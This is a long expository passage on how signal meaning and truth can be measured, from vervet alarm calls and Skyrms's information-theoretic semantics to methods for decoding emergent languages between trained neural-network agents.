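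Vervets sometimes give the leopard call when they see a cheetah. Most people would call this a mistake, because the call means "leopard" and there is no leopard. But once the observer records the cheetah, the probability of a cheetah given the call is above zero, so the call means "leopard or cheetah" and counts as true. If another monkey gives the same call at a rustling bush, the observer must add the bush to the call's meaning too.

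This reading works no better for the sloppy sexton in the Boston example, who hangs one lantern for land but also for one sea attack in ten. One lantern now means "land or sea", which is true whatever the British do. Birch remarks that real animal signals almost never rule out any state completely. If so, nearly all of them would be true but empty on this reading.

A short record can hide the problem. If an observer has heard a call 50 times and never with a snake present, the excluded-states reading makes "no snake" part of its meaning. But 50 uses without a snake are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with snakes being present for nearly 6 per cent of uses, so a longer record may include such a case. As long as senders keep to the same rule, more data can weaken the meaning but never sharpen it, whereas a method of measurement should become more precise with more data.

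Skyrms could accept all this and limit his claims to natural meaning. The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished natural meaning, as when dark clouds mean rain, from the non-natural meaning of words. On Grice's account, natural meaning leaves no room for error, because it makes no sense to say that those clouds mean rain but it won't rain. But Skyrms rejects the distinction and holds that all meaning is natural, and Birch agrees with him that there must be some way to bridge any gap between the two.

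### Ignoring rare uses

The quickest repair is to say that a signal means p whenever the probability of p given the signal reaches some threshold, such as 0.9. The probability that p is false then no longer has to be exactly zero. The leopard call can still mean "leopard" if cheetahs occasionally trigger it, and it is false when they do. Dretske considered this repair and rejected it for two reasons, both of which Birch endorses.

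His objection from conjunction is that a signal that carries the information that B and the information that C should also carry the information that B and C. Suppose that, given a call, the probability is 0.88 for a leopard, 0.07 for a cheetah and 0.05 for a snake. With a threshold of 0.9, the call means "no cheetah" (0.93) and "no snake" (0.95), but not "neither cheetah nor snake", which has a probability of only 0.88.

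His objection from transitivity starts from the principle that if a signal indicates some event, and that event indicates a leopard, the signal should indicate a leopard too. Dretske named this the Xerox principle, since a copy of a copy should carry the same information as the original. Suppose a second monkey repeats the leopard call of a first. When the second calls, the first has called 95 per cent of the time, and there is a leopard in 95 per cent of the cases where both call. If there is never a leopard when the second monkey calls on its own, the probability of a leopard given its call is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. This is below a threshold of 0.95, even though each link in the chain meets that threshold.

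Both principles matter to Dretske (1983) in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* because he bases his account of knowledge on information and treats perceptual knowledge as an internal state produced by the information it contains. Someone who only wants to measure how often signals are true can give up transitivity without losing much. Copies of copies lose accuracy, and an observer can compute the meaning of the second monkey's call from that monkey's record.

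Conjunction is harder to give up, because the truth-rate formula needs one set of states per signal rather than separate propositions that each pass a test. An observer can take the smallest set of states whose combined probability reaches the threshold. In the example that set is "leopard or cheetah", at 0.95. The propositions that follow from this meaning, including "no snake", are then consistent with one another. Excluding each state whose own probability is below a cut-off is a poor substitute. In the photograph game, which used 463 concepts, one trained sender used only two symbols. If each symbol covered half the concepts evenly, each concept would have a probability of about 0.4 per cent given its symbol. A cut-off of 1 per cent would exclude them all, and both symbols would be false every time.

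Even the smallest-set method creates a problem for measurement that Dretske had no reason to consider. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the observer chooses each signal's meaning so that it is true in at least 90 per cent of its uses, however the senders behave. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, mention that in some species most alarm calls are false, but the method could not produce that result with any threshold above one half.

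### Choosing the most probable state, or the states made more probable

Two other repairs don't use a threshold. On the most-probable-state reading, a signal means the state that is most probable given the signal. On the raised-probability reading, it means that the actual state is one of those with a positive entry in Skyrms's vector, where P(s | m) > P(s). Equivalently, senders use the signal more often in these states than they do on average.

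Both readings allow falsehood. If vervets give a call 90 times for leopards and 10 times for cheetahs, the most-probable-state reading gives the natural answer, "leopard". A record with many false alarms is a harder test. Suppose an observer logs 1,000 occasions: 20 with a leopard, 10 with a cheetah and 970 with no cat. The monkeys give the call on 18 of the leopard occasions, 6 of the cheetah occasions and 36 of the others. Given the call, the probability is 0.3 for a leopard, 0.1 for a cheetah and 0.6 for no cat. The corresponding entries in Skyrms's vector are 3.91, 3.32 and −0.69.

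| Way of assigning a meaning | Assigned meaning | 18 calls with a leopard | 6 calls with a cheetah | 36 calls with no cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded-states reading | Leopard, cheetah or no cat | True | True | True |
| Smallest set reaching 90% | Leopard or no cat | True | False | True |
| Most-probable-state reading | No cat | False | False | True |
| Raised-probability reading | Leopard or cheetah | True | True | False |

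A biologist would probably say that the call means "leopard", that 18 uses were true, and that the rest were mistakes or deceptions. None of the readings in the table gives that answer. The most-probable-state reading counts false alarms as true and leopard warnings as false. The raised-probability reading handles the false alarms, because it corrects for how common each state is. But the call makes cheetahs ten times more probable than before, so this reading still doesn't count calling at a cheetah as an error, which was the original problem case for Skyrms.

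One could combine the two ideas and choose, as the call's meaning, the state whose probability the call raises by the largest factor. In this record that state is the leopard, since the monkeys call at 90 per cent of leopards and 60 per cent of cheetahs. But if they mistook every cheetah for a leopard, they would call at 100 per cent of cheetahs, so the call would mean "cheetah" under this rule and their mistakes would count as correct calls.

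The most-probable-state reading also depends on how the observer divides up the states. Suppose that the 36 false alarms consist of 12 at antelopes, 12 at rustling grass and 12 with no visible cause. If an observer logs these as three separate states, each has a probability of 0.2 given the call. "Leopard", at 0.3, is now the most probable state, so the meaning changes from "no cat" to "leopard" even though the monkeys' behaviour is the same. Artiga, in *Models, Information and Meaning*, makes this partition problem his main objection to equating meaning with information in models of particular animals. He quotes Skyrms's remark that "the information is just there", with no need for intentions or biological functions. Artiga replies that the information in a model depends on which states the modeller includes, whereas what a monkey's call means should not depend on the modeller. Even an observer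 who only wants a truth rate therefore has to report the list of states with the result.

The most-probable-state reading also cannot give a signal an "or" meaning unless states tie for most probable. In Birch's example with 60 eagles and 40 leopards, it makes the call mean "eagle" and counts 40 per cent of uses as false. That may be right if the leopard calls are slips. If the monkeys instead have one call for both predators, the sender's frequencies are the same, but the reading wrongly counts the leopard calls as false.

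### Half-truths and degrees of accuracy

Skyrms did have a notion of error, but he applied it to probabilities instead of propositions. He said a signal contains misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of another state. He defined deception as misinformation that senders transmit systematically and benefit from at the receiver's expense.

Godfrey-Smith tests this against one of Skyrms's own games, which has three equally probable states. States 1 and 2 each have a different ideal action for the receiver, which gives the receiver a payoff of 10 and the sender 2. A compromise action gives the receiver 8 and the sender 10 in either state. In state 3, a single action gives both of them 10. At one equilibrium, the sender uses one message for states 1 and 2 and another for state 3. A receiver that gets the shared message cannot tell state 1 from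 state 2. Guessing between the two ideal actions would give it 5 on average, so it takes the compromise action and gets 8.

In state 1, the shared message raises the probability of state 2 from 1/3 to 1/2, even though state 2 is not actual. Skyrms therefore calls the message a half-truth, and because it likewise raises the probability of state 1 in state 2, he speaks of universal deception. Godfrey-Smith answers that the message means "state 1 or state 2", which is true, so the sender withholds information without saying anything false.

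If Skyrms is right about this game, any signal that makes two states more probable misinforms whenever senders use it in either state. The word "predator" would misinform when a leopard is present, because it also raises the probability of an eagle. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez finds that perfectly cooperative, non-exploitative signalling can count as deceptive on Skyrms's theory, which is another reason to doubt that every shift in the wrong direction is a falsehood. The raised-probability reading gives the same answer as Godfrey-Smith here, because it joins the raised states with "or" before the result is judged true or false.

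Godfrey-Smith also suggests replacing true and false with a degree of accuracy, measured by −log₂ P(actual state | m). This distance from the truth is zero if the signal makes the actual state certain and grows as the signal makes that state less probable. For Birch's call, it is 0.74 bits when an eagle is present and 1.32 bits when a leopard is. Computing these numbers requires no codebook, but their average over all uses of the call, 0.97 bits, is the uncertainty about the state that remains after the call. The measure therefore reflects how much uncertainty a sender's habits leave, not whether the sender keeps to an agreed code, so the swapped lantern code would count as perfectly accurate.

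### Whether anyone needs falsehood

Isaac (2017), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, thinks that the vector is already a complete account of natural meaning, and that trouble begins only when philosophers try to extract a state of the world from it. Damp grass can smoulder and smoke without a fire. The smoke still means that fire has become more probable, because smoke and fire usually occur together and one exception doesn't contradict that pattern. Likewise, a leopard call made with no leopard around carries the same change in probability as any other leopard call.

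Isaac's practical evidence comes from language processing. In 2007 Bullinaria and Levy described each word by a vector, computed with Skyrms's formula from how often other words occur near it. They tried several kinds of vector on tasks such as synonym questions from an English examination. This vector did best when all its negative entries were set to zero, and the unmodified version did worst. Isaac attributes the difference to limited data, since two words may never appear together just because the text is too short. This reasonable explanation also counts against the excluded-states reading, which depends entirely on the most extreme negative entries. But the tests concern which words are similar in meaning, so the vectors could do well even if every sentence in the text were false.

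Readers of the forum LessWrong have argued over the same issue less formally. In *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, Zack M. Davis imagines someone who says "dog" while pointing at a dog four-fifths of the time and at a tree one-fifth of the time. The word could mean "dog", with one lie in five, or even "tree", with four lies in five. It could also mean "dog with probability 0.8, tree with probability 0.2", with no lies. Davis thinks the signalling model favours this last reading.

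Davis's main example is a firefly that enters an area containing a potential mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so a flash makes a mate certain. Then a predator imitates the flash, and the approaching firefly is sure that there is no predator when there is one. Davis defines deception as making the receiver's beliefs less accurate to the sender's benefit, and this first imitation fits the definition. Eventually all predators flash and the fireflies adapt to the new frequencies. After a flash, the probability of a mate is now 2/3 and the probability of a predator is 1/3. Both probabilities have doubled, so both entries in Skyrms's vector are 1. Because the predator's flash now raises the probability of the true state, it is no longer deceptive by Davis's definition. Some philosophers accept this conclusion,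 but Davis wants to preserve the distinction between the mate's use of the signal and the predator's.

A commenter objected with the example of a population in which 49 per cent of people are good and truthful, 49 per cent are evil and truthful, and 2 per cent are evil liars. You ask a stranger "Are you good?" and the stranger says yes. The probability that the stranger is good rises from 49 to 96 per cent. If the stranger is a liar, the lie has worked, even if you know these statistics. But the answer also raises the probability that the stranger is an evil liar, from 2 to about 4 per cent, so on the raised-probability reading the liar's answer means "good or an evil liar" and is true.

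This result depends on the partition too. If the observer logs only "good" and "evil", the answer lowers the probability of "evil" from 51 to 4 per cent, and the liar's answer is false. The same happens in the firefly case, where the flash lowers the probability of "no mate" from 2/3 to 1/3. An adapted population makes lying disappear only if whoever draws up the list of states counts "a liar is speaking" or "a predator is flashing" as a separate state.

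Another commenter described a seeker looking for an object that is equally likely to be in the north, east, south or west. Two-thirds of witnesses are helpful, and the rest name the opposite direction. When a hostile witness answers "south" about an object in the north, the seeker's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, which is closer to the truth. But the probability for south rises to 2/3, so the seeker walks the wrong way. Under the most-probable-state reading, "south" means south and the answer is false, which is the sensible result. The reading works here because most witnesses are helpful, a condition that did not hold for the vervets' false alarms.

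A third participant defended Davis by pointing out that the phrase "evil liars" already assumes that words mean something apart from what they make probable. That seems right. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel draws the corresponding distinction for game theory. Lying requires accepted meanings for messages, while deception requires a model of how the audience interprets them. Someone who rejects codebooks can therefore still study deception, but cannot classify any message as a lie.

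By 2019 Skyrms no longer equated a signal's propositional meaning with the information it carries. Skyrms and Barrett observe that if the two were the same, the predator's flash would mean "receptive female or hungry predator", and "there would be no falsehood possible". A street vendor's "This is a genuine Rolex" would likewise be true if vendors habitually said it about fakes. They think this would erase useful distinctions, and they instead take meaning from situations in which sender and receiver want the same thing. Birch bases meaning on what the signal would convey under idealised conditions, and Shea and colleagues add a functional content based on what keeps the signal in use. All three proposals rely on something besides how often senders actually use the signal.

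Isaac's position remains reasonable for anyone whose only purpose is prediction. A receiver that knows a call comes with a leopard 30 per cent of the time, a cheetah 10 per cent and no cat 60 per cent gains nothing from hearing that some of the calls are "false". But the vector belongs to the type of call and is identical for all 60 uses, so it cannot separate the 18 calls made with a leopard present from the 36 made with no cat. It also leaves out the receiver's response. Shea and colleagues point out that a signal has the same informational content even if the receiver always responds with the worst possible action. Calcott, Pocheville and Griffiths (2020), in *Signals that make a difference*, argue that Skyrms's measure captures whether signals carry information, but not whether information flows through the network and affects what anyone does.

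Isaac allows one possible source of error. Information theory normally assumes stable probabilities, and if they change, a signal may convey a shift in probability that no longer matches the world. Agents that learn by trial and error change their rules constantly, so an observer could infer a codebook from the first 1,000 rounds and use it to judge the next 1,000. Birch's proof would not apply, because the observer would be judging different uses from those that determined the meaning. The first predator to imitate a mating flash would count as sending a false signal. But so would the sexton if he and Revere both swapped the meanings of their two signals after round 1,000, because the senders' record looks the same whether the sexton has begun to lie or the two men have changed their code.

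## Methods that build a dictionary from recorded messages

An observer can list by hand the situations in which vervets give a call, but neural networks may exchange thousands of different strings about situations with dozens of attributes. Researchers therefore write programs that search the message logs for a dictionary. Most of these programs use only the senders' side of the logs, so they face the usual difficulties of inferring meaning from use. A few researchers have also tested the resulting dictionary on a receiver.

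### Grouping objects by their symbol

Lazaridou and colleagues wanted to know whether the symbols in their photograph game stood for general concepts. They used a log of target objects and symbols, plus a human classification of the 463 objects into 20 categories such as weapons and mammals. The program groups objects by the symbol the sender uses for them most often, then finds the most common category in each group. Purity is the share of objects that belong to the most common category of their group. If symbol A covers a cat, a dog, a cow and a hammer, and symbol B covers a saw and an axe, then five of the six objects fit and purity is 83 per cent. The most common categories also provide a rough codebook, in which A means "animal" and B means "tool".

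Purity tends to rise with the number of symbols. A sender with a separate symbol for every object would score 100 per cent whatever categories the experimenter chose. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore estimated chance purity by shuffling the symbols among the objects and measuring again. Before the shuffle, the sender that used 58 symbols scored 46 per cent, and the senders that used only two scored 19 to 21 per cent. Lazaridou and colleagues report that all these scores were significantly above chance, and they describe the two-symbol codes as a noisy division between living and non-living things.

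The size of the advantage over chance is uncertain because the published table seems to contain a labelling error. One column is labelled as the difference between observed and chance purity, and its entry for a two-symbol sender with 21 per cent purity is 15 points. That would put chance purity at 6 per cent, but it must be at least 10 per cent. Two groups can match at most two categories, so a purity of 21 per cent requires some category to contain at least a tenth of the objects, and any grouping, even a random one, scores at least the share of the largest category. The numbers make sense if the column gives the chance scores. In that case the two-symbol code beat chance by 6 points instead of 15, and the 58-symbol code by 19 instead of 27.

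Even if the association between symbols and categories is real, the sender may be responding to something other than the category. Photographs of animals and tools also differ in colour, texture and background, so a sender that responds only to texture could produce groups with above-chance purity. To discourage this, Lazaridou and colleagues made a second version of the game in which the two agents saw different photographs of the same kind of object. For example, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. The agents still succeeded, and purity rose slightly, which seemed to confirm that the symbols named kinds of object.

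### Agents that could communicate about noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt both versions of the game and trained agents from 100 random starting points in each. To examine how the networks represented images internally, they first calculated how similar each pair of test images was in the sender's representation, in the receiver's, and in the input features that both networks had received. When agents trained successfully on shared photographs, the sender's similarities correlated almost perfectly with the receiver's (0.98) but only weakly with those in the input (0.33). For example, the similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the sender, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. A sender learning to name objects should have represented the two avocado photographs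 as more similar than they were in the input.

For the noise test mentioned earlier, Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the image features with random numbers. Guessing would succeed half the time.

| Photographs used in training | Success with shared photographs | Success with different photographs | Success with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for both agents | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs of the same objects | 98% | 83% | 87% |

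The agents in the second row trained on the version designed to make them communicate about concepts, but they did better on noise than on that version. Noise contains no animals or tools, so a dictionary of object categories cannot explain their success on it.

As further evidence that the sender was comparing the two images, Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped the target and the other image in pairs of noise inputs, and the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of pairs. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sender that gave each target a fixed label would also usually change its symbol after a swap, and would do so 98 per cent of the time if it had 50 equally common labels. Replacing only the other image would be a better test, since this should affect the symbol if the sender is comparing images but not if it is labelling the target.

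Suppose a symbol means that the target image is brighter at the top than the other image. Whether the symbol is true depends on both images, so an observer who logs only the target can't judge it. If this observer's dictionary translates the symbol as "animal", the observer will count it as false whenever the target is a picture of a car that is brighter at the top than the other image, even though the sender is following its usual rule and the receiver picks the right picture.

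These agents received their image features from a fixed network that other researchers had already trained. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) objects that such studies can relate an emergent language to the input but not to the agents' own perception of it, and describes experiments that vary the agents' visual processing instead. The objection limits what the noise result shows about perception, but the dictionary of object categories still fails, even when it is compared only with the input.

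### Predicting hidden variables from messages

Counting the uses of each message doesn't work well if messages are long strings or vectors that rarely repeat. In that case, researchers often wait until the agents have finished learning, then train a classifier, called a probe, to predict a known feature of the sender's situation from the message. They train the probe on part of the log and test it on the rest. Accuracy above a suitable baseline shows that the messages carry information about that feature.

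Cao and colleagues trained a probe on their negotiators' transcripts. One recurrent network processed the transcript of symbols, another processed the pool of items, and nine linear classifiers predicted each agent's hidden value for each of the three items and the number of each item in the accepted proposal. With cooperative agents, the probe predicted 81 per cent of the second agents' values correctly, compared with 20 per cent when it received a blank transcript and a blank pool. For the first agents, it got only 26 per cent right.

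The accepted proposals show why the probe's accuracy should be compared with a baseline that leaves out the messages. For self-interested agents, the probe predicted 94 per cent of the quantities correctly with the messages and the same share from the item pool alone, because these agents proposed to take everything. For cooperative agents, it predicted 80 per cent correctly with the messages and 57 per cent without them, so their messages did help.

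Probes can also decode continuous signals. Patel, Wani and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents*, trained a navigator to find coloured cylinders in simulated houses. The navigator had a camera and knew which colour to find next. A second agent, the "oracle", had a map of the cylinders and the navigator's position. In one version, every message was a pair of numbers. A linear probe identified the goal colour, one of eight, from the navigator's first message 69.7 per cent of the time. A second probe used the oracle's reply to predict the angle between the goal and the navigator's heading, ignoring left and right. It chose the correct one of four ranges 58 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance.

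In another version, each message was a division of probability between two words, and Patel and colleagues sorted the messages into three classes. This time they used a classifier to predict the class of the navigator's message from the goal colour, with almost 100 per cent accuracy. But the navigator used one class for red, white and black goals and another for the other five colours, so an observer who saw only the message could not have named the colour reliably. If all eight colours were equally common, the observer's best guess would be right a quarter of the time. An experimenter has to predict states from messages to find out what the messages reveal, because predicting messages from states shows only how consistent the sender is. Even a sender that always transmitted the same symbol would score 100 per cent on that test.

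If an observer treats the probe's prediction as the meaning of the message, the probe's accuracy on new games is the share of messages that count as true. For the cooperative second negotiators, that would be 81 per cent. But the other 19 per cent could come from false messages, values that the agents never communicated, or patterns that the probe failed to learn. A probe also learns a swapped code as easily as the original.

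Probes also don't show whether the receiver uses a message. Patel and colleagues found that the oracle's messages kept the same distribution when the goal was in the navigator's view, but replacing them with random messages at those moments did not affect the navigator's performance. The probe could decode information that the navigator was ignoring.

### Scoring pairs of messages and states

A probe does not produce a list of entries that a person can read. Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues (2024), in *Speaking Your Language*, built one with a measure from computational linguistics, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For a message m and a state s, the two steps are

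PMI(m, s) = log₂ [P(m, s) / (P(m) · P(s))]

NPMI(m, s) = PMI(m, s) / −log₂ P(m, s),

where P(m, s) is the share of rounds in which the message and the state occur together. The first quantity equals the entry for s in Skyrms's vector, because P(m, s) / P(m) is the probability of the state given the message. The second step puts it on a scale from −1 (the two never occur together) through 0 (they are independent) to 1 (they always occur together). Without this step, a message and state that always occur together would score 1 if they filled half the rounds and 6.6 if they filled one round in a hundred.

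The earlier record of vervet calls with many false alarms can serve as an example.

| State | Occasions | Calls | PMI | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 20 | 18 | 3.91 | 0.67 |
| Cheetah | 10 | 6 | 3.32 | 0.45 |
| No cat | 970 | 36 | −0.69 | −0.14 |

The program enters a pairing in the dictionary if its score exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the call means "leopard", the natural answer that none of the earlier readings of this record could give. "Leopard" would keep the highest score even if the monkeys called at all ten cheetahs (0.66 against 0.60), because the normalisation lowers the scores of rare combinations more than those of common ones. But with a threshold of 0.4, the call means "leopard or cheetah", and the truth rate rises from 30 to 40 per cent. The log provides no basis for choosing between these thresholds.

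Lipinski and colleagues applied the measure to a game in which agents must describe positions. The receiver sees a sequence of 60 different numbers. The sender sees only five neighbouring places in it, with the target number blanked out. The sender transmits three symbols from an alphabet of 26, and the receiver picks the target from five candidates. Since the sender cannot see the target number, it has to convey something like "two places to the right of 18". In trained pairs, the receiver picked the target more than 90 per cent of the time.

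The program builds the dictionary as follows.

1. It counts how often each complete message occurs with each special position of the target, such as the start of the sequence, and with each visible number in each place.
2. It counts how often each single symbol or pair of neighbouring symbols occurs with each visible number, wherever the number stands.
3. It calculates NPMI from these counts and keeps the pairings above the threshold.
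4. If part of a message now stands for a number, the program treats the remaining symbols as a possible word for that number's place relative to the target, and scores that pairing too.

In one dictionary, the message 11 11 11 meant that the target came first in the sequence. A 7 in the first position meant "two to the right of", and 0 2 in the last two positions meant 18, so 7 0 2 meant "two to the right of 18".

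The method can find only meanings that the experimenter has thought to count. It also assumes that a message either has one meaning as a whole or combines the meanings of its separate parts. If one symbol changes the meaning of its neighbour, the scores may be low even though both agents use the message consistently.

### Testing the dictionary on the receiver

Lipinski and colleagues then wrote their own messages using entries from a pair's dictionary, created new number sequences that those entries should describe, and gave the messages to that pair's receiver. A receiver that guessed would find the target 20 per cent of the time.

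| Type of message | Average accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete message for a target at or next to either end | 90% | 94% |
| Complete message for a number in a particular place | 36% | 37% |
| Composed from a word for a number and a word for its place | 30% | 78% |
| Word for a number only, with the rest set to 0 | 22% | 28% |

The average of 90 per cent supports the entries for the ends of the sequence, but those entries covered only about 1 per cent of the messages. The composed messages, which come closest to a language with words, averaged 30 per cent with a standard deviation of 21 points, and only about a quarter of the 16 pairs developed them. The 78 per cent in the paper's abstract is the highest result for composed messages. The words for places in that case clearly worked much as the dictionary defined them, but an average over a handful of pairs is weak evidence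 that the method can decode such messages in general.

Even these numbers are somewhat favourable, because Lipinski and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on this same test and tested only targets that the dictionary could describe. A dictionary with a few correct entries could therefore score very well while leaving most of the code unexplained.

Still, the test provides evidence that no correlation in the log can. The sender in the log chooses each message in response to everything it sees, so a symbol may occur with the number 18 because it means 18 or because it means something else that often accompanies 18. In the test, the experimenter chooses the message using only the dictionary, so if an entry omits something the receiver needs, the receiver will often fail. The second row of the table shows such a failure. Those messages had passed an NPMI threshold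 of 0.5, and the agents succeeded over 90 per cent of the time when they used the code themselves, but the receiver found the target only 36 per cent of the time when the experimenters chose messages by their listed meanings.

Lipinski and colleagues suspect that many messages depend on context. They compare this to English, where one can pilot a plane but not a car, even though "pilot" broadly means to operate a vehicle. A sender might likewise use one word for a number when it appears beside some numbers and another word when it appears beside others. The agents may also combine symbols in ways that a simple list of parts cannot capture.

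A dictionary can also pass this kind of test when an entry is wrong. Suppose the receiver in the photograph game picks the brighter picture, and most animal photographs are bright. If an experimenter sends the symbol listed as "animal", the receiver will pick the animal more often than not, but only because of its brightness. The experimenter therefore has to include cases in which the candidate meanings disagree, such as a dark picture of an animal beside a bright picture of a tool. Bouchacourt and Baroni's noise inputs did something similar by removing the objects and leaving only low-level differences.

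Lazaridou and colleagues had earlier put people in the receiver's place. To give the symbols ordinary meanings, they alternated the game with lessons in which the sender learned to label pictures with 100 object names. They then showed people 298 pairs of images, each with the name for the sender's symbol, and asked which image was more closely related to the name. People chose the sender's target 68 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Yet human players of another game had used any of the 100 names to describe the images in only 25 of the pairs. When the sender used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, all ten people chose the right picture, although "dolphin" was false of it under a codebook of ordinary meanings. A receiver can therefore succeed with a signal that is false according to the dictionary, because a loose association is often enough to choose between two pictures.

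### Finding rules without exceptions

Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, look for fixed patterns instead of statistical tendencies. Their input is a log of messages and a list of attributes for each image, such as its shapes. Suppose a speaker sends 5 1 9 for a red circle, 5 2 9 for a red square, 7 1 9 for a blue circle and 7 2 9 for a blue square. The program

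1. groups the messages by the value of one attribute, here red or blue;
2. finds the positions that never change within a group, which for red are the 5 in first place and the 9 in last place;
3. treats positions that vary together as a single combination;
4. discards positions that are the same in every group, here the 9.

The remaining rule is that 5 in first place means red. Grouping by shape gives the rules for 1 and 2 in the same way. The experimenter can also add derived attributes, such as whether both shapes are filled in.

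A requirement that a symbol never change within a group allows no errors in the messages, and neither does the excluded-states reading. Vanderplaetse and colleagues partly avoid this problem on one of their two datasets by cleaning the log first. They generate 100 images for each combination of two shapes and a spatial relation, and discard any message that makes up less than 15 per cent of the speaker's messages for that combination. The discarded messages include likely errors, so an observer who wanted a truth rate should restore them after finding the rules and count how many break a rule. However, an error that made up 20 per cent of the messages for a combination would survive the cleaning and could prevent the program from finding the rule.

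The program produced its most readable rules on these simple drawings. In one set of speakers, seven of the ten symbols in a message never changed. If the two shapes were different but both filled in, the other three symbols were all 10. The program found no rule for the position of one shape relative to the other. The messages may still have carried information about position, because a symbol that went with "right" nine times in ten could fail the test for a constant. Listeners also identified the target only 24 to 36 per cent of the time on this dataset, depending on how the networks processed the images.

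On photographs of people, animals and round objects, listeners succeeded about 95 per cent of the time, but the rules were harder to use. With one type of speaker, each rule was a long combination of symbols for a single attribute value, such as "skateboarding", with no reusable parts. Vanderplaetse and colleagues acknowledge that their program may struggle with such codes. They did not test the rules by feeding messages built from them to the listeners, the test that exposed the weak entries in Lipinski and colleagues' dictionaries.

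The methods described so far choose each dictionary entry separately. In concept matching, a program chooses all the entries together so that each symbol gets one concept and each concept one symbol. Suppose symbol A occurs 60 times with red things and 50 times with round things, while B occurs 55 times with red things and 10 times with round things. If each entry is chosen separately, both symbols are assigned "red". One-to-one matching maximises the total number of co-occurrences, so it assigns "round" to A and "red" to B, which gives 105, against 70 for the reverse. This prevents one common concept from being assigned to most of the symbols, but it also rules out synonyms and symbols with several meanings. It still depends on the experimenter's list of concepts.

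### Whose messages belong in one dictionary

Combining the messages of all agents that were trained together gives a larger log and more reliable counts, but it works only if the agents share a code. Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, tested this with agents that each saw half of an image, exchanged messages and chose one of ten captions for the whole. Every agent both sent and received messages. After training, two agents had a high success rate with each other, but an agent playing with a copy of itself succeeded only 10 per cent of the time, the level of chance.

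Each agent had learned to understand its partner's code but not its own. Suppose the first agent uses A for cats and B for dogs, while the second does the opposite. They can still communicate perfectly, because each can interpret the other's messages. But if both send the same number of messages about each animal, a dictionary built from all their messages will show no link between the symbols and the animals. A dictionary built only from the first agent's messages will make everything the second agent sends look false.

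In groups of three, four, five, eight or ten agents where every pair played together, the agents did as well with copies of themselves as with others. Graesser and colleagues conclude that a shared code emerges if and only if there are more than two agents. The "only if" is too strong as a general rule. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) also found that paired agents did worse with copies of themselves, in a task where the pair had to coordinate on picking up the more valuable of two items in a small grid. As remedies, they propose using larger groups or making agents sometimes play with copies of themselves during training, which gives an agent a direct reason to understand its own messages.

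Having more than two agents does not always lead to a shared use of symbols. In Cao and colleagues' negotiating community, five agents shared a partner but used symbols differently. They always played the second role with that partner and never needed to understand one another. In Graesser and colleagues' groups, by contrast, every agent had to both understand and address every other. Who communicates with whom, and in which roles, seems to matter as well as the number of agents.

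A single agent may need two dictionaries, one for each role it plays. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a game in which one agent knows about a fruit, the other about two tools, and they must choose the better tool for the fruit. The agents swapped roles between rounds, but they expressed the same meanings differently depending on which of them was describing the fruit. An observer who built one dictionary from both roles would have mistaken this regular difference for inconsistency.

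Shared codes also change through contact. Graesser and colleagues brought separately trained communities together, then had earlier and later versions of the agents play each other to compare the new code with the old ones. When one community was larger, its code almost completely replaced the other, so a dictionary of the smaller community's code would soon have been out of date. Communities of equal size developed a new code. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues found that when each agent played only with its immediate neighbours, codes became less similar with distance. Such groups have no sharp boundary between one code and the next.

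It is safest to start with a separate dictionary for each sender in each role, and to combine two dictionaries only if each predicts the other sender's messages in a part of the log that the program has not used. If the agents can both send and receive, pairing each agent with a copy of itself provides a second check. Neither check requires the observer to know what any message means.

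## Meaning read from how receivers respond

When a vervet hears the leopard call, it runs up a tree. An observer can take the call's meaning from that reaction instead of from the occasions on which other monkeys give the call. On this response reading, a signal is true when the receiver's usual action on it is the best available action in the actual state. If a(m) is the action that the receiver takes most often on signal m, and u is the receiver's payoff, the assigned meaning is

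C(m) = the set of states s in which u(s, a(m)) ≥ u(s, a) for every available action a.

Revere defends the road when he sees one lantern, and the road is the right place to defend only if the British come by land. One lantern therefore means "land", and it is false when the sloppy sexton hangs it for a sea attack. Unlike on the excluded-states reading, senders' mistakes don't weaken the meaning, because C(m) does not depend on the sender's rule.

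For a vervet, climbing a tree is presumably the right response when a leopard or a cheetah is near, but it wastes feeding time when there is no cat. Of the 60 recorded calls, the 24 made with a cat present would then be true and the other 36 false. Calling at a cheetah no longer counts as a mistake, because the same escape works.

To apply this reading, an observer has to know the receiver's available actions and payoffs. This is easy with trained agents, whose reward function the experimenter wrote, and hard with monkeys. Receivers that hedge are a problem even when the payoffs are known. In Skyrms's three-state game, the sender uses one message for states 1 and 2, and the receiver responds with a compromise that is not the best action in either state. Every use of the message is therefore false under this reading, although the message correctly rules out state 3. The observer can instead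 accept any action close to the best one, but then has to choose a threshold.

The reading also fails if the receiver ignores the signal. If the sexton hangs one lantern every night and Revere always defends the road without looking at the lantern, his "usual action" on one lantern is still to defend the road. The lantern would then mean "land" and be true on 60 per cent of nights. An observer must therefore check that the signal affects the receiver before reading a meaning from the response.

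### Testing whether a receiver listens

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if some message from another agent changes its expected behaviour. They admit that nearly any pair of agents with a communication channel will meet these definitions to some degree, so the useful question is how strongly the agents meet them.

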